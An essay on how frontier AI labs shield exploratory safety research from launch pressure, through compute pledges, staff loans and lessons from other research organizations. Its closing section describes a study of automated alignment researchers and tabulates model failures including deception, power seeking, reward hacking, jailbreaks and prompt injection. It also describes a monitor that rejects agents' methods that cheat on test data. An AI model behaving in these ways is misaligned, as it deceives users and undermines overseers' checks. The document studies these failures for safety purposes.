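# How frontier AI labs protect exploratory safety research from release deadlines

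## Exploratory safety research and the ways release deadlines reach it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They build products on those models and launch new ones every few weeks or months. They also employ researchers to study how to make AI systems safe. Much of that research concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety researchers and product teams report to the same management and share the same compute, the processor time needed to train, run and study models.

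Exploratory safety research is research whose result, use and finishing date nobody can predict. Release work is the safety work that a particular launch requires, such as testing the model and writing its safety report. When a launch and a long exploratory project need the same people or processors, usually only the launch has a set date.

Labs have tried protective arrangements, which are rules, budgets, teams or outside channels meant to keep exploratory research going despite that competition. Inside the company, a lab can reserve compute, protect working time, or set up a dedicated team with its own leader, staff and research aim, separate from the groups that build and ship models. In embedded work, by contrast, safety staff work inside those groups. A lab can also support outside research through grants, academic partnerships, open tools and external fellows, whom it funds and mentors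 for a fixed term without employing them. Finally, it can publish an agenda of the research questions it intends to pursue.

### Two examples of safety work

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) called it a "big, risky bet". Anthropic hoped researchers could one day inspect a model roughly as a programmer reviews code, and so distinguish a safe model from one that only appears safe in tests. In 2023 nobody could say whether or when this would work. Anthropic wrote in the same document that safety methods may be "extremely hard to plan out in advance", and described its research plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change.

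Testing a finished model for biological risk is very different from exploratory research. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests reported in one system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch. They include virology questions, short computational biology tasks, and a check on whether the model can help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Several come from outside suppliers. The work takes skill, but the tests exist before the model does, and the report has a clear place for the results.

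Companies have also publicly committed to some of the safety work tied to releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as a model's usefulness for making biological weapons, and commit the companies to test whether their models are getting close. A lab that skips such a test breaks a public commitment on a known day, but if it lets an interpretability project slip by a month, it breaks no commitment that an outsider could point to. This difference alone would push work towards the launch, even in a company where everyone means well.

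The boundary is blurry in places. Anthropic divided its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities (new ways of training models to behave well) and alignment science (testing whether those ways work). Its example of a disputed case was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The method makes models both better behaved and easier to sell, so a product group has its own reasons to fund it. Work that only shows a lab how much it doesn't know has fewer backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a related distinction. It says responsible development needs safety work closely tied to building and deploying models, and it looks to independent researchers for "blue-sky" ideas that may fit no single organization's roadmap.

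### A release cycle and the four resources

A release cycle is the scheduled sequence of training, testing, documenting and launching a model. The final stage can be short, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026. According to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the outside tester Apollo Research received one checkpoint, or saved version of the model, on 24 January and another on 26 January. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days for its tests, and its American counterpart had a week. Staff then have to add the testers' findings to the system card before launch.

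Apollo issued no formal assessment of that model and expected that the experiments it would need to develop would take significant time. This illustrates why exploratory work matters to releases. Twelve days is enough to run an existing test, but new tests have to be developed earlier, on a different schedule. A launch can interfere with that earlier work through four resources.

Release deadlines most obviously affect exploratory research by competing for researchers' time. The people who best understand a model's failures are useful both for studying them over years and for testing next week's release. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in his three and a half years there, according to his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The News International's *OpenAI safety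 leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint as being that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Because Robinson's complaint is about the quality of safety work around launches, it is good evidence of the pace but only indirect evidence that exploratory projects lost staff to launch work.

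Compute is the second resource, and the testimony about it is more specific. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article that drew on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers outside language models, or granted too little to validate the research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research takes up most of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true, because a lab can spend most of its compute on long-term research into language models and still give other research too little. Neither account separates out safety research, so the article shows how OpenAI rations compute but not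 how safety projects fared. The closest evidence on safety projects is Fortune's 2024 report that OpenAI never fulfilled its 2023 pledge to give one safety team 20% of its compute.

Launches compete for compute again once customers arrive, because answering them also uses processors. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra safety compute has to come from the other two. Cutting capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it also postpones the better services that customers would get at the end of the race. If those services are valuable enough, it is better to take the compute from customers; otherwise, some should come from capability research as well. In Gan's baseline, moving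 compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. The starting probabilities are inputs to a simulation, so they aren't evidence of the size of the danger. The model is useful for showing that a lab can protect safety compute from its own capability researchers and still lose it to a popular product.

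The third resource is managers' attention. When a project needs an executive to approve its processors, the executive must first find time to consider it. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. A former senior employee told the newspaper that there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but that getting resources for it was so hard that one felt like a "second-class citizen". It is hard to tell in such cases whether managers are too busy to support a project or disagree with it. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left after OpenAI's leaders refused his appeals for more staff and compute, but people familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist thought Tworek's approach was scientifically wrong, so the leaders might have refused him even if they had had more time.

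Release deadlines can also affect whether researchers get permission to publish. A paper about a weakness in the current model describes a flaw in something the company is selling, so the communications staff preparing the launch have an interest in when the paper appears and how it reads. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. This is one person's account from two years ago, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Labs also have respectable reasons to hold papers back. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up the field.

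### What a loan of staff costs

An invented example puts rough numbers on the first of these resources. A team of six has an eighteen-month project. Its lab launches four models a year, and for each launch the team lends two people for six weeks. (Four launches a year is a plausible pace: Robinson's 12 reports in three and a half years average out at 3.4.)

Eighteen months is 78 weeks, so a team of six starts with 6 × 78 = 468 person-weeks. The six launches in that period take 2 × 6 = 12 person-weeks each, or 72 in total, which is about 15 percent of the team's time. If the loans continue until the work is done, the team averages about 5.1 people instead of six, and the project takes roughly 92 weeks instead of 78, finishing a little over three months late.

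That figure assumes people lose no time when they switch between jobs. They do lose time, but labs publish no measurements of how much, so it has to be estimated. Suppose each returning researcher needs two weeks to remember why an experiment was set up in a certain way, rerun code that colleagues have since changed, and read what came out in the meantime. Twelve returns would then add 24 person-weeks, raising the loss to 96 person-weeks, or about 21 percent.

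The project can lose more time to waiting than to either of these. If the two absent people maintain the software on which the others run experiments, the remaining four may have little to do. In the worst case the project stops during every loan, losing 36 of its 78 weeks, or 46 percent of its working time. Most teams would presumably lose much less, since four capable researchers will find something useful to do. But the loss depends on who is lent, and a launch manager will tend to ask for the people who know the systems best.

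Rotating the duty spreads the burden but doesn't remove it. With launches thirteen weeks apart and staff loaned out for six weeks each time, the full team is together for only seven weeks at a time. An experiment that needs all six people for ten weeks can never run without interruption. A sensible team leader will start choosing questions that fit into seven weeks, which changes the project in a way that counting person-weeks won't show.

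Some of the 72 weeks are still well spent. OpenAI argues that deployment reveals problems early and gives concrete evidence of what works, and a researcher who has just watched a real model fail may then ask a better research question. This seems right for research on failures that today's models already exhibit, but less convincing for research on failures that nobody has yet seen, which is where much of the exploratory work lies.

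### Five questions for judging an arrangement

A protective arrangement is worth something if it changes what happens in those six weeks. Five questions help to find out.

1. What was promised? A share of compute or a number of staff can be checked later, while a statement that safety is a priority can't.
2. What was delivered? A budget line helps nobody if executives turn down the requests made against it.
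3. Who can withdraw it? If the executive who owns the launch date can also suspend the arrangement, it will be weakest when the researchers need it most.
4. How long did it last? A project of eighteen months gets little from a guarantee of six.
5. Did the research continue after a reorganization? A team can close while its work carries on elsewhere, and a team can keep its name while its members do something else.

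Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dozens had already moved, mainly from groups that train and run models. The promise is unusually concrete, but the source for how it is being carried out is the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nothing in Mathur's report suggests that anyone outside management could stop the company from moving the same people back, and the transfer is too recent to show whether it will last under pressure. The employees are going to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Much of that could be urgent work on the next model, so a large transfer to safety may add rather little to exploratory research.

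### Limits of the evidence

Labs publish little about their internal budgets, so the first two questions are often hard to answer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. Chen's "majority" of compute for long-term research is a similar claim. Both may be accurate, but neither specifies what the company counts, which an outsider would need to know to assess it.

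Much of the remaining evidence comes from former staff, or from current staff who speak anonymously. They know things that outsiders don't, but they may not be representative, since contented researchers seldom contact reporters. Even ten sources, which is a lot for a newspaper article, are a very small share of a company of thousands. One former OpenAI engineer, who says he didn't leave because of any personal drama, describes his account in *Reflections on OpenAI* as "my little window" into a big place, and angrier witnesses have an equally limited view. People can also disagree about what a departure means. When OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics left in the same week of August 2026 as other senior staff, a source told Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that the departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

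Current employees have reason to keep quiet. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after investigating their contacts with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this account. Either way, their former colleagues will probably be more cautious about describing their working conditions to outsiders. Outside evaluators face limits too. METR, which took part in a pilot inside OpenAI, said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share.

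The hardest bias to correct is that some failures are more visible than others. When a lab closes a team, journalists can date the event, and Gizmodo could compile a timeline of closures and departures at OpenAI from public news alone. When a team keeps its name and web page but executives refuse its requests for processors, there is no such event to report. Fortune's account of the unfulfilled compute pledge appeared only after OpenAI had disbanded the team, and the refusals might still be private if the team had continued in its weakened state. Quiet success is hard to see for the same reason, because journalists have no event to report when a group simply keeps working for five years. A count of known closures is therefore a poor measure of how often protection fails.

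## Evidence from other research organizations on protecting long projects

Companies and research funders outside AI have faced the same conflict for much longer, and scholars have had better access to their records. The standard account is *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), in which James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, called the search for new possibilities "exploration" and the refinement of what an organization already does "exploitation". An organization that only explores collects undeveloped ideas and never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits gets stuck with methods that are worse than others it could have found.

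### Why organizations underfund exploration

Exploration and exploitation compete for the same money and people, and exploitation has an advantage because its results arrive sooner and are clearer. A launch team knows within days whether customers like a feature. A research project may take years, may fail, and may help a department other than the one that paid for it, so nobody is sure whom to credit. March described the returns to exploration as less certain, more remote in time and "organizationally more distant" from the people who decide.

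The advantage then grows, because success at a familiar task makes people better at it, which makes further success more likely and unfamiliar tasks look worse by comparison. An organization can become so skilled at an inferior method that it never gives a superior one a fair trial, even if nobody there is hostile to research.

March also simulated an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. They learn from a shared set of official beliefs, which is updated to reflect the views of people who are more accurate than it is. When everyone adopts the official view quickly, disagreement disappears early and the remaining errors become permanent. Some turnover then helps, because recruits know less on average than the people they replace but know different things. If the world keeps changing and nobody leaves, the organization's accuracy rises for a while and then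 falls to chance. These results come from a simulation, not company data, but AI labs do work in a field where the facts keep changing.

Competition can also encourage exploration. March showed that when many rivals compete to be first, an organization may gain more from unusual results than from a slightly better average. This gives a lab a reason to explore new ways of making models capable. The incentive is weaker for safety research, because rivals can also use a published safety method, so the lab that funded it gains only part of the benefit.

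### Manso's model of a known and an untried method

Gustavo Manso, an economist at MIT, asked in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) how an employer should pay people if it wants them to explore. In his model, a worker has two periods and can succeed or fail in each. The known method succeeds with a known probability, p. The untried method has a lower expected probability of success, e, but a success in the first period raises the estimate to s, which is higher than p. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method first, keep it after a success, and return to the known method after a failure.

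Using the known method twice gives 2p expected successes, while exploring gives e + es + (1 − e)p. Exploring does at least as well when e ≥ p / (1 + s − p). The worker can accept worse odds at first because the first attempt also shows which method to use next.

In an invented example, the known method works half the time. The untried method has an even chance of being sound, and it works 80 percent of the time if it is sound and never otherwise. Its chance of success is therefore 40 percent at first and 80 percent after one success. The threshold is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 38.5 percent, so the method is just worth trying. A researcher who earns the same bonus for each success can expect the following number of bonuses, depending on the employer's rules.

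| Employer's rule | Known method | Untried method |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success in either year, job safe | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Bonus in either year, dismissal after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bonus for first-year success only, job safe | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bonus for second-year success only, job safe | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With equal bonuses, the researcher does better by using the untried method than by repeating what she knows only if she keeps her job after an early failure and still earns something for a later success. Moving the whole bonus to the second year makes the untried method clearly better, even if she would be dismissed after a failure (0.32 to 0.25). Under that dismissal rule, though, she would have a 60 percent chance of losing her job after one year.

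Manso's full problem is harder because the employer sees only successes and failures, and the researcher might also do nothing. A guaranteed salary would protect her from failure but also pay her for idling. The best contract for exploration pays nothing extra for a first-year success and rewards success in the second year. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.28 times as likely under the untried method as under the known one, while a first-year failure is only 1.2 times as likely. Two successes are better evidence that she explored, so the employer should pay for those. For a riskier method, early failure can be the better evidence, and the best contract may pay a bonus for it.

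These protections work only if the researcher believes the employer will keep them. Manso proved that a series of short contracts cannot reproduce the best long contract for exploration, and that under some conditions short contracts can't produce exploration at all. A bonus for success this year encourages her to use the known method, while a payment for failure this year encourages her to do no work. The employer may have to promise to keep people it would later prefer to dismiss. For a lab, who can withdraw a protective arrangement therefore matters more than how generous it looks when announced.

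### Long grants in the life sciences

The best test of these ideas comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organization, typically appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so scientists can drop a failing idea without asking permission. If HHMI ends an appointment, it keeps funding the scientist for two more years while they look for other money. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder, lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. NIH reviewers are also less forgiving at renewal than HHMI's.

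The working paper *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes because it had no data on HHMI's runners-up. Those prizes were small, and the winners still needed NIH grants.

The researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from career age, gender, type of laboratory, earlier funding and earlier high-impact papers. They dropped people who had no plausible counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. Then they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in talent between the groups.

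By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. The increase was 55 percent for papers among the most cited 5 percent in their year, and about 97 percent for the top 1 percent. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, although this figure comes from a simpler comparison that does not subtract earlier differences between the groups. People who take larger risks would be expected to fail more, and the extra failures are hard to explain if HHMI merely chose scientists who would have succeeded anyway.

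The two groups performed about equally for the first three years, and HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A review at the end of year three would have found no benefit from the longer grants.

HHMI tolerated failure only for a limited time. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and 28 percent of the remaining ones after the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. This is close to Manso's contract, which delays judgment until after an early period of leniency.

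Selection could still explain part of the result. HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and an expert panel may be able to spot people about to do something new before their publications show it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but pointed out that the two groups had worked on similarly novel topics beforehand. That reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a panel also reads plans and letters. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubted that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

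The direction of the effect seems believable, partly because failures rose along with successes, but its size is much less certain. The estimate combines the effects of freedom, time and money on scientists who were already exceptional, so a lab that copied only the five-year term should expect a smaller effect.

### Separate units inside a company

HHMI has no products to launch, whereas the managers who protect new work inside a company also have to run its existing business. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. The companies had organized these attempts in four ways.

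Fifteen of the 35 attempts were "ambidextrous", meaning that the new project had a separate unit with its own processes and culture, but its leaders belonged to the company's existing senior management. Nine used teams drawn from several departments, which worked inside the organization but outside its management hierarchy. Four used independent units with no support from management. The other seven stayed within the ordinary structure. More than 90 percent of the ambidextrous attempts (at least fourteen of the fifteen) succeeded.

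The rate is impressive, but the sample is small. Companies chose the structures themselves, and executives may give separate units and senior sponsors to projects they already believe in. The attempts were also product launches, so the market could judge them sooner than anyone can judge most safety research. The combination is useful because separation protects daily work from the older business, while a senior sponsor protects the budget. A dedicated safety team without such a sponsor looks more like one of the four unsupported units.

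The literature review *Organizational Ambidexterity* describes a rival school of researchers who think separation is unnecessary. They favor keeping both kinds of work in the same unit, with a supportive culture that lets employees do each. Embedded safety work depends on this approach, so it needs managers who accept that some of their staff's time will produce nothing for the next launch.

A team that has permission to fail may still avoid risk if it doesn't trust that permission. Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites and created a central fund for experiments, so that a failed trial would not hurt a division's budget. The bank set the team a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the bank and feared that too many failures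 would make them unwelcome.

### The decline of Google's 20% time

Google's best-known protection for new ideas was a rule that let engineers spend a day a week on their own projects. Braverman (2013), in *Giving 120% effort*, quotes a news report that the founders, in their 2004 letter to investors, credited the rule with many of the company's most significant advances. One was AdSense, an advertising product that by 2013 brought in about a quarter of Google's revenue. Engineers also used the time to start Gmail.

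In August 2013, Quartz's *Google's "20% time," which brought you Gmail and AdSense* cited former employees in reporting that 20% time effectively no longer existed. Google had not abolished it, but an unnamed source quoted in InfoQ's *How Googlers Use Their 20% Time* (2013) said the company had begun to require managers' approval. 9to5Google explained that managers were reluctant to give it because Google closely monitored their teams' productivity.

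Google replied that 20% time was still part of its culture, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013) quoted a manager who said such projects usually proved worthwhile. Some engineers said they had never needed permission. One of them said in Quartz's *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead* that he had used the time for over seven years, but he agreed that it was "as good as dead". He blamed stack ranking, which ranks employees against one another. Others said they could still run side projects but needed the full working week to meet their goals, so 20% time had become "120% time".

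These accounts conflict, several are anonymous, and none includes a count of hours that would resolve the conflict. Each may be true of a different team. But they all describe how a rule can remain official policy while putting the employees who use it at a disadvantage. An engineer who spends every Friday on an uncertain project is ranked against colleagues who don't. This matches the third row of the table above, where only success this year is rewarded and the known method is the better choice.

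### What carries over to an AI lab

March's account of feedback applies almost unchanged to AI labs, since launches give them quick and visible results. The problem of trust applies too, because safety researchers who expect a review after each launch have the same reason as the Bank of America team to choose low-risk projects, whatever the company's leaders say about taking risks. Google's experience suggests looking at how a lab rates its researchers and their managers, as well as at the hours or staff it promises.

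The HHMI study carries over less well to AI labs. A lab can switch a researcher's processors to serving customers the same day, whereas a product team has no use for a biologist's bench. HHMI could also judge its scientists by five papers, but citation counts are little help in predicting whether a safety method will work on a more capable model. Finally, HHMI's scientists took four or five years to pull ahead, and a lab with four launches a year would release 16 to 20 models in that time. Anthropic's interpretability program has been running since 2021, so it has had that many years.

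A biologist can still use a result that takes five years instead of three, but a safety project may finish after the lab has replaced the models it studied or deployed the dangerous system the project was meant to make safe. Manso noted that exploration is worth more when people can use what they learn for longer, so it is worth less when they have less time to use it. Suppose, in the earlier example, that second-year work has only a probability q of being done in time to count. The untried method then yields 0.40 + 0.62q useful successes and the known method 0.50 + 0.50q. The untried method is better only if q is above 83 percent, so even a one-in-five chance of being too late would favor the known method.

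This looks like a strong argument for spending the time on release work, but it holds only if the known method keeps working. If more capable models reduce the method's second-year success rate from 50 to 30 percent, exploring is the better choice whenever the chance of finishing in time is above one half. People who disagree about long safety projects often disagree about how much time is left and how quickly today's methods will stop working. Neither can be determined from HHMI's record or Google's.

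A lab can still improve its odds without knowing either number. In Manso's model, exploration requires prompt feedback, because a worker who doesn't learn that the first attempt failed can't switch to another approach. An eighteen-month safety project therefore needs early results that can redirect the work, and reviewers who won't close the team for changing direction.

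## Reserved computing power

Early results that can redirect a safety project usually come from experiments, which need processors. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune report mentioned earlier, describes how OpenAI allocated them. Management gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra graphics processors for a new project, which executives granted or refused. A team therefore knew its compute for about three months at a time.

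Hiring doesn't solve a shortage of processors. If an experiment takes a week on 400 processors, a team with only 40 needs ten weeks, assuming the experiment can run on so few at all. The team can therefore complete five such experiments a year instead of 52, and five more researchers would bring more ideas but also a longer queue. A lab can also shift a team's processors to a launch without moving any staff, so an outsider who counts staff won't notice the change. If the lab reserves a fixed share for the team before the launch comes up, the team can plan a series of experiments, and an executive who wants the processors has to break a rule, which is harder than turning down a request.

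### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The summary at the top of the announcement gave the same percentage but no time period for the compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

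The figure was so large because the research plan required computing power as well as staff. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

Less than a year later OpenAI closed the team. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its regular budget was far smaller, and executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

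Leike made the complaint publicly when he resigned. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is stronger evidence because he led the team and gave his name. Kahn's other sources stayed anonymous, saying they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. The article cites no budget document from any of them, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

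Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought that once Sutskever was gone from daily work, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its allocation. If they're right, the team's compute was never reserved in any useful sense, because researchers shouldn't have to argue for compute that is reserved for them.

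OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike with a post thanking him and calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development, which would favour release work.

In a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI maintained that year that it had always meant the commitment to cover the whole company, and that it was honouring it.

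The 2023 announcement partly supports this reading. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams" to contribute. However, the purpose of the compute had changed by 2024. In 2023 OpenAI promised it for controlling superintelligent systems, and described making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate work. Altman's 2024 phrase, "safety efforts", could include both. OpenAI could therefore have met the 2024 version by testing its next product, even if the research named in the original pledge received less compute than promised.

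### How much compute the pledge covered

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or one or two percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Let 100 units be one year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the first interpretation, the company sets aside a fifth of those machines for four years, which gives safety researchers 20 units a year and 80 in total. Under the second, it spreads a fifth of a single year's use over four years, which gives them 5 units a year and 20 in total. The table shows what happens if the company's total compute triples every year. (The growth rate is only an illustration.)

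| Year | Total compute | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.74% | 0.19% |

Over the four years, the company uses 4,000 units, of which safety research gets 80 (2 percent) under the first interpretation or 20 (0.5 percent) under the second. If OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power each year, safety research would get 800 units, ten times as much as under the first interpretation and forty times as much as under the second. A company could accurately describe any of these three commitments as "20%" in a press release.

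The promise is weaker still if most of the compute comes late. If the schedule were 1, 1, 1 and 17 units over the four years, the team would have been due less than one unit when it closed, so OpenAI could have given it almost nothing and still been on schedule. Kahn's sources rule out that the team received a fifth of the July 2023 compute, but they don't establish whether it received a twentieth.

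The word "secured" is ambiguous because companies sign contracts for processors long before receiving them. If OpenAI counted future deliveries, it based the pledge on more computing power than it was running in July 2023, and the pledged share of its total would have shrunk more slowly as the company added machines.

A shrinking share of compute does little harm to some research. A project on small models can do as much with 20 units in the fourth year as in the first. But a project that has to study the newest model will usually need more compute as models grow, and questions about superintelligence tend to need the newest model. In Gan's baseline simulation, a lab that diverts compute from its customers to safety research should concentrate it in the early years rather than save most of it for the fourth.

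### Terms for a workable reservation

For researchers to rely on a reservation of computing power, it must specify the total from which their share is calculated, the period it covers, the priority their jobs get in the queue, and who audits it. The total could be all the compute the company uses in a quarter, including compute used to serve customers. The period needs a schedule of the amount due each quarter and a rule for what happens to the remaining compute if a team closes.

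Priority is easy to overlook because a percentage doesn't show who gets computing power first. A lab could supply 20 percent on average over a year and still give the safety team nothing in the six weeks before each launch. Idle reserved processors are expensive, so it would be sensible to lend them to other teams, provided the safety team can get them back within, say, a day. Without that right, the safety team would get only the processors that product groups aren't using.

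Gan tested rules that give safety a constant share of compute and found that a lab loses little by committing before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capability. Training on human ratings may advance capability too, and a pledge could exclude it along with other work that a product group would fund anyway.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records that an auditor could use to verify an industry-wide slowdown. The method would also suit a safety pledge. A company logs each job with its processor-hours, user, model and data, then sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat and argue that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would still allow a useful measurement of capability research, which takes 66 percent of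 compute in one of their example disclosures. Exploratory safety research might take only a few percent, so the error could hide most of it. An auditor would also have to decide whether a given interpretability run was exploration or a check for the next launch.

### What labs disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has come closest to publishing how much computing power it reserves for exploratory safety research. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that labs report how they allocate compute and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI took about 12 percent. Scripps News'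 *AI is now building its own successor* instead reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The EconoTimes version seems more likely because one of Anthropic's three proposed measures is how much research AI performs.

The 6 percent is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week. It is a share of research compute, so if research took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have 3 percent of the total. The figure also does not separate exploratory work from release work. Most importantly, Anthropic has not committed to maintaining this share, so the company could halve it without breaking a promise. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, but they would still have no reserved amount to check the figures against.

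OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that new safety monitoring had added about 20 percent to its compute use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17 percent of the total. That would almost satisfy Altman's 2024 wording even if no compute went to exploratory experiments.

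No comparable figure from Google DeepMind is known. None of the three labs is known to have publicly committed in 2025 or 2026 to reserving a stated share of compute for exploratory safety research.

### When AI agents do the research

The automated researcher that OpenAI wanted in 2023 now exists in a limited form, and it makes compute more important relative to staff. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, said that alignment progress was "bottlenecked by human researchers" because there were more promising directions than people to pursue them. An AI agent that can do some of this work eases the shortage, since a lab can run another copy whenever it has the processors.

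*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested such agents on ten known problems. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix one problem in a small open model.

| Alignment failure | What the flawed model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
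| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure something it knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
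| Reward hacking | Pursues a substitute for what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude. The monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agent then saw its own and the others' results and tried again.

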